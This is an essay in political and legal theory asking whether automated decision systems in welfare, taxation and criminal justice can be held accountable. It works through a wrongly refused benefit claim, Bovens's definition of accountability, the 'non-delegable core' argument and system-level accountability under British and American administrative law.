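# Can automated governance be accountable when no person makes each decision?

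## What is being asked, and the terms the question needs

Automated governance is the exercise of an institution's authority over people through software that settles individual cases. Governments have brought software into welfare, taxation and criminal justice. Some of it only advises an official, but some issues the decision itself. In those cases no person chooses the outcome for the individual, although people wrote the law, bought the system and run the agency. Lawyers, philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether anyone can properly answer for a decision made this way. Some think the people who design and run the system can, much as a minister answers for a department. Others think at least some decisions are rightful only if a person makes them.

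### One claim in two offices

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, imagine a government that is about to offer money to people of modest means. It can hire officials to process the applications or install a system that decides every claim alone. They stipulate that both options make roughly the same number and types of errors. They use the case to argue that it can be good if nobody bears moral responsibility for a mistake. The case is also useful more widely because it holds accuracy fixed, so if anything is wrong with the automated system, it cannot be that it makes more errors.

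Suppose a woman on a low income applies for a benefit. The month before, her employer paid her overdue wages in a lump sum. The office treats this as regular monthly income, which puts her over the income limit, and refuses her claim even though the law entitles her to the benefit.

In the staffed office, an official read the file and made the mistake. A tribunal can ask her why, and she can say that she mistook the payment for salary, misread the guidance, or had forty files to clear that morning. Her supervisor can press her on the answer and can retrain, reprimand or dismiss her. But a real official may have forgotten the file by the time anyone asks, and may give a reason she put together afterwards.

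In the automated office, software produces the refusal. A log may partly explain it by showing that the lump sum was counted as income and that the total crossed the limit. A programmer can explain how the system classifies payments, a manager can explain why the agency bought it, and the minister can explain why the department does without officials. The tribunal can question them all about the system, but it cannot question anyone about a judgement on this woman's file, because nobody made one. Sanctions are also available. A court can order the agency to pay, the agency can dismiss the manager, and parliament can force the minister out. The agency can also correct the software or switch it off, but that is more a repair than a penalty.

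Timing also makes accountability harder. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, residents take their grievances to elected officials after the outcomes appear, but designers and the people who authorised the system set its priorities much earlier. Whoever chose to count every credit to a bank account as income may have decided the woman's claim two years before she applied.

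The automated office has plenty of people who can explain things, face questions and suffer consequences, but none of them decided this claim.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Whether it matters that no person makes each decision depends on what accountability means, and public bodies use the word for almost any virtue. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a superior. The actor can be a single official or a whole organisation.

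For Bovens, the last element requires only the possibility of consequences, which may be as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can then press the minister, who presses the agency.

The definition also excludes several things that agencies often offer in place of accountability. Publishing the benefits agency's source code is transparency, which may help a forum but does not create one. Consulting claimants before the launch is participation rather than accountability, which in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. The power to switch the system off is control. Bovens argues that accountability is one form of control, but that orders, budgets and regulations are also forms of control and do not require anyone to justify anything.

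The automated office can be accountable under this definition, with the agency as the actor. But the definition doesn't specify whether the agency has to justify refusing this woman or running a system that refuses some number of people like her. A good justification of the system may not adequately justify refusing her, and much of the disagreement about automated governance is over which justification a citizen can demand.

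Delegation means giving another party, or a system, the power to decide in one's name while keeping the authority from which that power comes. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Each party accounts to the one that delegated to it, so those in the middle are both actors, who give accounts, and forums, which receive them. Voters only receive accounts, and the official who carries out the policy only gives them. Automation removes that official, and her supervisor, who used to question her, now has a system to inspect.

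Accountability is easy to confuse with three other things. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome, which usually requires control and knowledge. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, with or without blame. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of an exercise of authority, and it is a separate matter whether people believe it rightful (their belief is perceived legitimacy). Each can turn up alone:

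- A minister resigns over an unlawful refusal by a clerk she never met. She has given her account and taken the consequences, but she is not to blame, she owes no damages, and the refusal was never rightful.
- A neighbour knows that the woman qualifies for the benefit and keeps quiet out of spite. He is blameworthy, though he owes no forum an account, no law obliges him to speak, and he has no authority over her.
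- An insurer must pay for a burst pipe. It did nothing wrong, has no conduct to justify and governs nobody.
- An electorate chooses a parliament by secret ballot. That is a rightful exercise of authority if anything is, yet voters answer to no forum, none of them has to pay for a bad result, and no single voter controlled it.

Mainz and colleagues distinguish between being responsible for an outcome, being an appropriate person to hold responsible, and actually being held responsible. These do not always go together. If the agency dismisses the wrong official over the lump sum, it holds someone responsible who was not. A forum can therefore meet every item in Bovens's definition and still blame an innocent person. This is one reason why finding someone to answer for the automated office does not settle who, if anyone, is at fault.

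Scholars disagree about how legitimacy relates to accountability. Tshilidzi Marwala (2026), in *Rational Opacity*, argues that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if no one can explain it, contest it or answer for it, which makes accountability a condition of legitimacy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, separates the two: legitimacy requires reasons that are accessible to the people a decision binds, while accountability requires the relation between an actor and a forum that Bovens describes. Rost compares six governance arrangements and rates the American regime for AI medical devices "strong" on accountability but only "adequate" on legitimacy. These are one analyst's ratings, but they show how an institution could answer well to its overseers while giving the people it governs less access to its reasons than they are due.

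### What kind of software

The benefits case is vague about the kind of system used, and Mainz and colleagues use "AI systems" for everything from simple rule-based programs to deep learning. The kind of system affects what an explanation of the refusal would contain.

A fixed-rule program applies conditions that somebody wrote down. If it counted the lump sum as income, a line of code or a table of payment types made it do so, and with decent records one can find out who put it there and on whose instructions. The error is a bad rule, and administrators and courts have long dealt with bad rules.

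A statistical model estimates a quantity from past cases. COMPAS, a program that some American courts consult at sentencing, uses criminal history and demographic proxies to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The developers of such a model choose the data, the target and the method, which together determine the weight given to each factor. They do not choose the weights directly, as a drafter chooses an income limit. Rost points out that a reviewer with statistical training could still assess how COMPAS reaches its estimates, but that the vendor's trade secret claim prevents this.

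An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it selects itself. An agent given the task of settling claims might look up the employer's payroll record, write to the woman to ask about the payment, or do neither. Explaining the refusal would require explaining why the agent took those steps, even though no person had specified them.

The original case depends on a system near the harder end of this range, one so complex and autonomous that the government could not reasonably foresee how it would respond in all conditions. A calculator that applies fixed income limits hardly meets that description, so an argument that works for an agent may fail for the calculator.

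### A worry older than computers

Max Weber, the German sociologist, described modern bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, as administration by calculable rules and without regard for persons. He thought this was a large part of its technical superiority. He also noted that many jurists of his time resented the image of the judge as an automaton that takes in the papers and the fee at the top and drops out the verdict and the reasons at the bottom. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he distinguished the honour of an official, who conscientiously carries out an order even when he thinks it mistaken, from that of a political leader, who answers personally for what he does. If Weber was right, the refused claimant should hold the minister answerable, rather than the official, even in the staffed office.

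Hannah Arendt saw the same arrangement as a danger. In *On Violence* (1970), she described bureaucracies staffed by people as "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible. Tradition identifies tyranny with government that does not have to account for itself. By that standard, she argued, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one left to ask for an account.

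The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The staffed benefits office has this problem too. A drafter left "income" undefined, someone wrote careless guidance, a manager set the quota of files, and the official who signed the refusal may be the least to blame of the four.

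Thompson thinks individuals can still be responsible. A later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), sets out two tests. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse someone if it was deliberate or negligent, and a manager need not have foreseen the particular error if errors of that kind were probable. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is not an excuse either, because everyone in the office could say it, and then no one would be responsible.

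But he concedes that even after a forum has given every individual the blame they deserve, the harm done by a large organisation can still exceed the sum of that blame. Some forums do not assign individual blame at all. The American commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to, although it interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

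Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the head answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. After automation, a forum can still hold the organisation or its head to account. Judging individual contributions becomes harder because the person who contributed most directly is gone, though the people who specify and buy the software usually take the place of the drafter, the guidance writer and the manager.

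### Two kinds of emptiness

Arendt's Nobody suggests a void at the centre of government, and political thought offers two quite different reasons for calling such a void necessary.

One idea is that only a person can fill the void. Rules, forms and machines may do most of the work of governing, but at some point someone has to take responsibility for the decision, and a machine cannot. The researchers Engin and Hand similarly describe a "non-delegable core" of governing decisions. If they are right, automated decisions within that core are defective, however accurate they are and however thoroughly auditors inspect the system. Defenders of this idea must also say whether refusing a benefit belongs to the core or is routine.

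The other reason comes from the French political philosopher Claude Lefort, whose essays on democracy were published as a collection in 1986. In Lefort's view, the king's body gave power a visible owner under monarchy, whereas democracy leaves the place of power empty. Tomaž Mastnak explains that those who exercise public authority cannot appropriate power for themselves. The place is symbolic, so it can be empty even when every government post is filled. Elected officials hold office for a limited time, and others may contest what they do there. Lefort contrasts this with the totalitarian ruler, whom he called the Egocrat. *From the Critique of Totalitarianism to the Invention of Democracy*, an essay on his work in the journal *Logos*, describes this ruler as claiming to unite in himself the foundations of power, law and knowledge.

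Lefort was writing about Stalinism and democracy, so applying his idea to benefits software extends it. If the agency's system determines the facts about the woman's income, decides what "income" means in law and stops the payment, and no tribunal may review any of this, then the system has filled the empty place that nobody may own. Lefort's idea, extended this way, gives no reason to think that a machine's lack of ambition would make it the ideal occupant. If a tribunal can overturn the refusal and parliament can repeal the scheme, Lefort's condition seems to be met even though no official makes the decision.

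The same office can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. An automated system with a strong right of appeal may keep the place of power empty but leave vacant a seat that a person ought to fill. An official who has the final word and cannot be removed fills the seat but also takes possession of the place of power.

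## The view that some decisions must be made by a person

The idea that some roles can only be filled by a person got its current name from *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), by Zeynep Engin, of University College London's computer science department, and the statistician David Hand. Writing about AI systems that supervise other AI systems, they argued that some functions of government must stay under human authority, however capable machines become, because democratic legitimacy requires it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by Engin, Gordon and colleagues including Hand, gives a fuller and stricter version of the idea. Supervising a function may be enough to keep it under human authority, but the later version requires a person to be present in the act of deciding. Supervision from a distance and checking the output afterwards do not count.

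The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because, as Engin and colleagues summarise him, they have no compassion or wisdom. That objection weakens if machines get better, or if officials turn out to have little compassion themselves. Engin and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving open whether software can judge well. Their claim is about who answers for a decision, so it would stand even if the benefits software made fewer mistakes than the staff.

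### From accountability to presence

Engin and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Authority over people is legitimate only if someone bears responsibility for using it, and others can sanction, remove or overrule that someone.
2. The chain of authorisation behind a decision must end in such a person.
3. In some cases no rule written beforehand can settle what to do, and the people who wrote the rules have not decided those cases.

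It follows that in such cases a person has to make the decision.

The demand for someone to sanction depends on a distinction between accountability and a weaker property that they call answerability. Software is answerable in their sense if the agency logs what it does, inspects its logic and audits the results. It is still not accountable, because it cannot bear responsibility. (An agency can remove or overrule software, so the argument must depend mostly on the claim about responsibility.) They think the party that bears responsibility must be human, because authorising is a relation between humans. They cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, among others, in support of this and add little argument of their own. Their definition also includes "a human agent or institution", so the agency itself could be the one that answers.

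Before software, authority passed from voters down to civil servants, and courts and appeal bodies could revise the resulting decisions. This chain can break even where people run everything. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament keeps control of data protection and medical device regulation, which govern the AI that Scottish and Welsh hospitals use. The authority behind that AI therefore bypasses the bodies that voters elected to run those services.

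Engin and colleagues use the claim about rules to answer the objection that people design the software, so its decisions are theirs. They reject the objection only for decisions inside the core, which they define as those that cannot be specified in advance. They again rely on Hart, who observed that general words have a settled centre and an uncertain edge, so someone has to choose when a new case falls at the edge. For example, a monthly salary is plainly "income", but a legislature may never have thought about an employer who pays several months of overdue wages at once, even if a tribunal can later work out the right answer.

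People who hold this view also think that whoever exercises judgement must answer for consequences that nobody could fully foresee, sometimes years later. Even if a program gave exactly the response a wise official would have given, in their view it would only have simulated judgement, because it cannot answer for what follows.

### What falls inside the core

A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or context-dependent moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The examples are a bail decision, a child protection referral and a single welfare determination.

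Engin and colleagues call this the decision-level form, and they add an aggregate one. A platform that takes down one post does little to democracy, but millions of such choices can narrow what citizens get to know and discuss. Nobody could usefully take part in each choice, so they call for an institution that continuously watches the whole pattern and has the power to correct it. The same reasoning applies to welfare. If the software refuses everyone who receives late wages, each claimant can appeal, but the pattern shows up only across many files, and an official who handles one file at a time might never notice it. So even on this view, having a person in every decision would not be enough. Part of the remedy is similar to what is proposed by those who would hold someone answerable for the system as a whole.

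Engin and Hand expect governments to delegate decisions inside the core anyway, because of what they call the accountability-capability paradox. As a system improves, an agency has more reason to hand decisions to it, and an official has more difficulty finding good grounds to overrule it. She starts to defer, and if she always defers, she has delegated the decision even if it is still formally hers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes another way officials can end up delegating decisions. People stay competent to oversee a task by doing it, and they lose practice once the system does it for them. An official who last assessed a claim herself three years ago would be a poor judge of an unusual one.

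The paradox is a good argument against asking people to supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do so. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that these people may simply take the blame for failures that others shaped. But the paradox is also a problem for Engin and colleagues, who identified it. If a system is so good that nobody can sensibly second-guess it, a person making the decision will either follow it and add nothing, or depart from it and usually make things worse. Engin and colleagues answer that institutions have to keep human authority real by design, since better technology never will. They also hold that a state fails the public when it declines a capable system that would materially improve outcomes. They don't say how many extra wrong refusals a government should accept so that a person makes each one, which any government adopting their principle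 would have to decide.

### Ministers who never saw the file

In the model of accountability that Engin and colleagues take from the industrial state, a minister is personally responsible for every decision made under her authority, answers to parliament, and can lose her post, even though she has seen almost none of those decisions. If she still satisfied the demand for someone to sanction, a minister can satisfy it for the automated office too. Parliament can question her about the treatment of lump sums and force her out over it.

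People who hold this view could reply that, before automation, the minister stood at the top of a chain of people. She answered for a refusal that an official had made, and a forum could question everyone from her down to that official. When software makes the decision, the chain no longer leads to a person who decided.

This reply depends on which end of the chain is meant. Authority passes down from voters through parliament and the minister to whoever settles the claim, which in the automated office is software. Accountability passes back up to a minister whether a person or software settles the claim. Engin and colleagues write of both accountability that ends in a minister and authorisation that ends in a human decision-maker. The example of the minister supports the first but not the second, which is the one that requires a person to decide each claim.

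People who hold this view have a practical reason to worry about lower-level decisions. When AI agents carry out a sequence of decisions about welfare or immigration, the designers, buyers, deployers and overseers can all blame one another, and none of them bears responsibility as a minister does. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, with new participants. A statute could deal with much of it by making one named official answerable for everything the software does, without requiring that official to decide any claims.

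The Ake Elden Archive's *Institutional Answerability*, an undated summary of a theory about institutions that delegate judgement to predictive systems, holds that responsibility does not lie only at the top. It rejects both the idea of a single responsible engineer and the dissolving of accountability into "the system". Whether answerability is preserved depends on specific roles, procedures and records. An institution should therefore ask which relations of answerability it has left implicit, which it has quietly transferred, and which it abolished when it brought in the software. At the benefits office, automation abolished the supervisor's power to ask an official why she refused a claim. The claimant may still have a formal right to ask for reasons, but with no one assigned to give them. Naming a minister would not repair either loss, though better procedures might repair both without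 requiring an official to handle every claim again.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

A person can therefore be open to sanction, and be at the end of a chain of responsibility, without having decided the case. The argument that a person must decide the case also depends on the premise that writing the rules does not count as deciding it.

If nobody decides an unforeseen case when software applies a rule to it, perhaps nobody decides it in a staffed office either. Officials also meet facts that the rule-writers never imagined, and they often deal with them by following guidance that somebody else wrote. An official with forty files waiting who counts every bank credit as a claimant's income, because the guidance tells her to, has hardly exercised more judgement than a program would. Weber's conscientious official would refuse the claim even while thinking the guidance mistaken.

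The best reply is that an official who reads the file may notice a payment four times the usual size, and ring the employer or take the case to her supervisor. Legislators rely on this when they leave a word like "income" undefined. But she can do it only if the agency gives her the time and permission, and many agencies do not. An AI agent might also notice the payment and write to the employer. A defender of the core has promised not to rely on the quality of the output, so she cannot object that the agent would do this badly. The defender has to say that, however well the agent did it, the judgement was not made by anyone who could answer for it.

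That may be too quick, because people can give a system more than rules. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a principal, the person on whose behalf a system acts, who sets its agenda in the form of reasons. She does not hand it a closed list of rules or an opaque target to optimise. Others can then ask her to explain and justify the agenda, and she becomes open to blame only if her answer fails. (The paper calls this answerability too, but means a person's duty to give reasons, whereas Engin and colleagues use the word for what one can log and inspect in a system.)

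Suppose the head of the benefits agency instructs the software to work out what a claimant has to live on now, because the benefit exists to meet present need. Even if she never thought about overdue wages, she can use the reasons she gave the software beforehand to explain to a tribunal why her instruction counts against refusing this woman. Her authorship therefore seems to extend at least partly to a case she did not foresee.

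Engin and colleagues' argument is strongest when the reasons in a case conflict, and such cases are far fewer than all those the rules did not foresee. Present need may favour spreading the lump sum over the months in which the woman earned it. Fairness to another claimant, whose employer paid on time and who lost the benefit in those months, may favour counting it. If the software weighs the two and refuses, the head of the agency can defend both considerations, but she cannot explain why one outweighed the other in this case. She can only say afterwards whether she agrees.

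Other writers disagree about how much delegation changes. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* treats the ethical failures of AI as failures of governance that stem from human design choices, even where opacity makes it hard to tell who made them. On that account, the woman should hold the people who designed and commissioned the system responsible, much as she would the people who wrote bad guidance. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that the change is deeper because organisations increasingly separate judgement from decision-making. In his view, people are still responsible, but the conditions under which they can exercise that responsibility have changed. In the benefits office, the head of the agency would have the judgement and the software would make the decision, whereas defenders of the core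 want the same person to do both.

### How much of government the core would cover

A decision that meets any one of the four criteria belongs to the core. Automatic speed camera fines and computer-issued penalties for late tax returns are both uses of coercive power. Read literally, the principle would require an official to decide every fine, although few people think an automatic penalty for late filing is illegitimate, and the facts in such cases are seldom in doubt.

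The criteria also fit badly with the argument for them. Engin and colleagues say that writing the rules does not count as making a core decision, because rules cannot settle such decisions in advance. But a rule can completely settle a late-filing penalty, so their reason for requiring a person does not apply, even though the penalty is coercive and therefore meets one of the criteria. Their conclusion adds to the uncertainty, because there they exempt any decision that touches no fundamental right, coerces nobody and can be reversed, without mentioning moral judgement.

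The view could be revised to require a person only when the stakes are serious and the decision calls for judgement that no rule could settle beforehand. A sentencing decision would usually meet both conditions, but a late-filing penalty would not. The revised view would cover fewer decisions, since a state could automate a grave decision by writing a rigid enough rule for it. For example, a law that imprisoned everyone whose tax return was a day late would need no judgement to apply. A defender could rightly say that such a law is unjust whoever applies it, but then the requirement that a person decide would not be what protects people from it.

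The authors leave it to others to decide which decisions in criminal justice, immigration, welfare and child protection a person must make. But they define a fundamental right narrowly, as one whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards.

Another way to narrow the view is to reserve certain steps in a procedure for people and let software handle the rest. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, which concerns expert work with AI assistance, defines non-delegable junctures as stages that resist delegation however capable the system is, and for which people write the standards of quality. Its main example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. One of the three junctures in that example is the repeated refinement of the codebook that defines the categories. In a benefits agency, the closest equivalent would be for people to decide what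 "income" covers and revise the definition as odd cases come in, while software applies the current definition to each claim. This would take far less human work than having a person decide every claim, but it would not have helped the refused woman unless someone had already come across a case like hers.

### What the person affected is owed

Perhaps a person must decide this woman's claim because the state owes that to her. Officials' accountability to parliament does not explain the requirement. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a decision by a machine can itself be an injustice, even if human experts agree that it was right. It holds that where someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially in life and liberty, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. The argument follows the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who ties dignity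 to people's standing to make demands of one another. It gives Engin and colleagues the reason they need for requiring a person to decide. If the state owes this to the person affected, a minister cannot meet that obligation by answering to parliament.

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) makes another argument for this view, which would still apply if algorithms were free of bias and unfairness, by drawing on three of Arendt's ideas. Plurality means that people meet as distinct individuals and as equals. Natality is the human capacity to begin something new. Judgement, in her sense, means assessing a particular thing while imagining how others would see it from where they stand. An algorithm that learns from past data works differently. A spam filter, for example, can classify messages fairly well from the frequency of words such as "click" and "guarantee", without taking into account what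 the messages mean.

This argument has limits as a defence of human officials. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* argues for protecting practices in which people exchange arguments as equals and reach a shared decision, and it accepts that unequal power often makes these practices hard or impossible. A benefits interview was seldom an exchange between equals. The argument is stronger for a jury, a town meeting or a patients' group than for a welfare office, where the woman would mostly want someone to read her payslip.

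Both arguments face the objection that a right to a human decision guarantees only that a person decides, and that person may be prejudiced, tired or unwilling to explain herself. A state can guarantee reasons, a hearing and the correction of mistakes directly, and software may sometimes help to provide them. If the claimant already has these, a human decision adds a person who is responsible for the result.

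Having a person decide a prison sentence seems worth the money and delay, and perhaps even some loss of consistency. Someone sentenced to ten years in prison can reasonably want the judge to have concluded that he deserves it. Few people would feel similarly wronged if no one took personal responsibility for their parking fine. Dignity is therefore a plausible reason to require a person for some decisions, but for fewer than the four criteria cover. Its implications are least clear for the many decisions that fall between prison sentences and parking fines in seriousness, such as benefit claims.

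### The refused claim

Engin and colleagues include a single welfare determination among the decisions that their criteria typically govern, but they leave the exact boundary in welfare open. The agency's refusal to pay the woman shows why they might do so. The agency can largely remedy the mistake if it can pay her the arrears next month and she has savings, but not if she loses her flat in the meantime. Withholding a payment is not obviously coercion, though demanding one back under threat of court action would be. How to classify her overdue wages is mostly a question about the meaning of a word, but it is also partly a question of fairness.

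An agency that accepted a modest version of the view might let software approve ordinary claims and send the difficult ones to an official. But the official would see only the claims that the software classified as difficult. The woman's case probably wouldn't have been among them, because her file looked easy once the software had misread the lump sum.

Sending every refusal to an official avoids this problem because the agency doesn't need to know which refusals are hard. But it costs more and doesn't catch wrongful approvals, which may matter if the agency later asks for the money back. To meet the demand for presence, the official would have to decide the claim herself rather than merely approve the refusal. She would need enough time to find the payslip and the power to pay the woman without anyone else's approval.

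## The view that answering for the whole system is enough

On the opposing view, the state owes the woman a well-run system and people who must answer for it, but not an official who reads her payslip before refusing her. This is called system-level accountability, in which a forum holds identified people answerable for the design, use and overall results of a decision system, rather than for each decision. Its defenders think large governments have long worked this way.

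### Deciding in the minister's name

Legislatures regularly give power to bodies whose work they cannot judge in detail. The US Congress may do so if it gives an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges then review the agency's reasons and records without redoing its work. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses this experience to ask when people should let AI systems help govern other AI systems, for instance by proposing the level of risk at which a company must test a model. Caputo's first lesson is that legislatures can empower an expert body without losing control of it, by limiting its task and keeping some matters for themselves. Where they cannot judge the substance, they require the body to follow set procedures, give its true reasons and let affected people take part. The last lesson is that relying on someone who knows more is not always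 a bad idea. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and unlike a program, an agency is made up of people whom Congress can summon.

British law goes further and treats many officials' decisions as the minister's own. The rule is named after *Carltona*, a 1943 case about a factory the government had requisitioned. Officials may exercise a minister's functions in the minister's name, and the minister is responsible for what they do. Francis Taylor Building's *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' seminar slides, quotes later judgments that call the official the minister's alter ego. For that reason the judges avoid the word "delegation", although the arrangement is delegation in the broader sense.

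The rule exists partly because there are so many decisions to make. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions principles and recent perspectives* discusses a case in which a court applied similar reasoning to the power to set conditions for demonstrations. There were many demonstrations and the conditions were technical, so someone junior would almost inevitably set them. The court added that the official must be senior enough for the power in question.

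The argument from numbers applies to software at least as well, and the minister can answer for an automated office as she does for a staffed one. The idea of an alter ego is harder to extend. A court that asks whether an official was senior enough assumes that there is an official, whom the department appointed and can instruct or dismiss, and software has no rank. A defender could instead ask who approved the system, and argue that a senior official who approves its treatment of lump sums uses the minister's power once, for all claims. That seems a reasonable extension, but the official has decided a policy on lump sums, and saying that she has also decided this woman's claim takes a further step.

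*Carltona* also has a limit that believers in a non-delegable core will recognise. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court concluded that Parliament meant the Secretary of State to personally exercise a power to keep people in custody, possibly indefinitely. The legal scholar Paul Daly notes in *Escape from Carltona?* that judges have doubted whether the importance of the interests at stake should matter, but that liberty seemed to count in an earlier prison case too. A court that requires a particular minister to decide is unlikely to accept a program in her place. But benefit claims are very different from indefinite detention, and officials have always settled them in ministers' names.

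### Where the discretion went

When caseworkers decide claims, the minister answers for people who use their own judgement. In 2002, Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described what happens to that judgement as agencies computerise and change from "street-level" to "screen-level" and then "system-level" bureaucracies. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) take their main insight to be that civil servants cede discretion to IT systems. In practice, a fairly small number of designers and data analysts then hold it. If an analyst makes a mistake about overdue wages, it affects every claimant in that position, rather than the one claimant a caseworker's mistake would affect.

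This helps the case for system-level accountability, because if accountability should follow discretion, a parliamentary committee can question ten analysts more easily than two thousand caseworkers. The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, adds that automation avoids the shirking, bribery and favouritism possible among officials. He thinks a program can carry out the law more accountably than officials do, as long as its designers answer to the public and follow the statute. But the analysts may work for a private supplier, and their choices look like data preparation, so a committee may not know that it should call them.

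Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people credit a machine with moral agency it does not have. They insist that ethics sinks result from design decisions and that institutions that build them are negligent. Their framework has three requirements. People must be answerable for every decision that an AI system makes or affects, and these people need both discretion and something to lose. They must be able to verify that the system works correctly. A public agency should introduce AI only where this harms neither its faithfulness to legislation nor its capacity to keep the state stable over the long term, which they call stewardship.

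A person can meet the second requirement without understanding the inside of a model, by comparing what goes in with what comes out. Schmitz and Bryson call this functional evaluation and consider it always feasible in a bureaucracy. That is too optimistic for the woman's claim. Her bank record shows a large credit, so given the income limit, the refusal looks correct to anyone who compares the two. A reviewer would find the mistake only by also obtaining the payslip.

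Defenders of the view tend to overlook a problem raised by the third requirement. Stewardship depends partly on civil servants having different moral outlooks, so that some of them question instructions or blow the whistle. When an agency replaces its caseworkers with one program, the responsible people become easier to find, but the agency loses many of the colleagues who might have told them they were wrong.

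### Whether a learned model can satisfy administrative law

An agency can easily produce a fixed rule about lump sums in court, but not a statistical model that found its own patterns, and some lawyers doubt that an agency may use such a model to decide cases. Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing American law can accommodate this use, and Coglianese has since restated the argument under the three relevant doctrines.

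The first is delegation. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, but a learning algorithm needs a stricter one, because somebody must be able to state its objective mathematically. Coglianese therefore expects automation to push legislatures to set clearer goals.

He argues that American courts have never demanded complete explanations from agencies. An administrator who penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. An agency using an algorithm could similarly describe the algorithm's type, its objective and the data it processes, and then show that the results are at least as good as those of the existing process. The agency would still have to show that it had considered the main design options.

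Under the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, due process requires a court to weigh the private interest at stake, the chance that a different procedure would reduce mistakes, and the cost to the government. A system that is both cheaper and more accurate does well on the last two. Coglianese also points out that people can make poor decisions. A 2011 study found that among the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security office, the share of disability claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

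The thermometer is a good analogy when the system measures something that people can check independently. But whether overdue wages count as income depends on what the statute means, which no instrument can measure. Comparing the model with the existing process does not help if officials have always made the same mistake, because a model that repeats their error will pass the test.

Coglianese also relied on judges' habit of deferring to agencies on technical matters. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a Supreme Court that has since become more sceptical of claims to expertise. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of statutes, so judges would now decide what "income" means in a federal programme. Caputo proposes that courts should presume the technical side of an agency's system is reasonable if the agency documents, tests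 and monitors the system and has independent auditors verify this. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

The court would then judge whether the agency checked its work, which judges can do, and leave auditors to find out whether the system behaves as the agency claims. One worry is that this adds another layer of paperwork to a government that already has too much. Caputo accepts this risk and says the proposal has failed if the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the systems.

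### Reasons the public can judge

Satisfying a court is only part of being accountable. In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In forensic accountability, someone such as a judge assesses conduct against an existing norm. In agent-centred accountability, a principal demands an account from those who work for her, using criteria she sets. Pamuk thinks Coglianese and Lehr may be right about existing legal rules. But a learning system, like a budget, creates new winners and losers, so she thinks officials owe the public the kind of defence they would give for a new policy.

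Pamuk separates five things that officials could justify: the outcome in an individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how (and how well) developers trained it to do so, and its effects across society. Most technical work on explaining AI addresses the first two. She argues that officials should focus on the other three, in language the public can follow and in forums that can impose sanctions.

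Pamuk's best example is British, although it involved no machine learning. When the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams from going ahead in 2020, the government used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results and its ranking of pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. She argues that the algorithm broke no law. Officials explained that they had designed it to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages, which let people connect a particular choice with the students it had hurt. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. But the education secretary, whose instructions the regulator had followed, kept his post for another year.

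The case shows that the public can hold people to account for a system without any individual decision being found wrong. It is weaker evidence that official justifications brought this about, because hundreds of thousands of families got good or bad news on the same day and could compare their results. Benefit claimants, by contrast, receive their letters one at a time and seldom know one another.

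Pamuk uses the exam algorithm to argue against the philosopher Seth Lazar, whom she reads as basing legitimacy on proper procedure, meaning clear rules, no discrimination and due authorisation. The algorithm had all three, and the public still rejected it. But Lazar asks for more than procedure in another work, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), which is mainly about online intermediaries such as search engines and social networks. He holds there that algorithmic power is properly exercised only if it aims at justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by people with the authority to use it. By that standard, the exam algorithm could fail on its ends, even though it followed its rules and a minister had authorised it.

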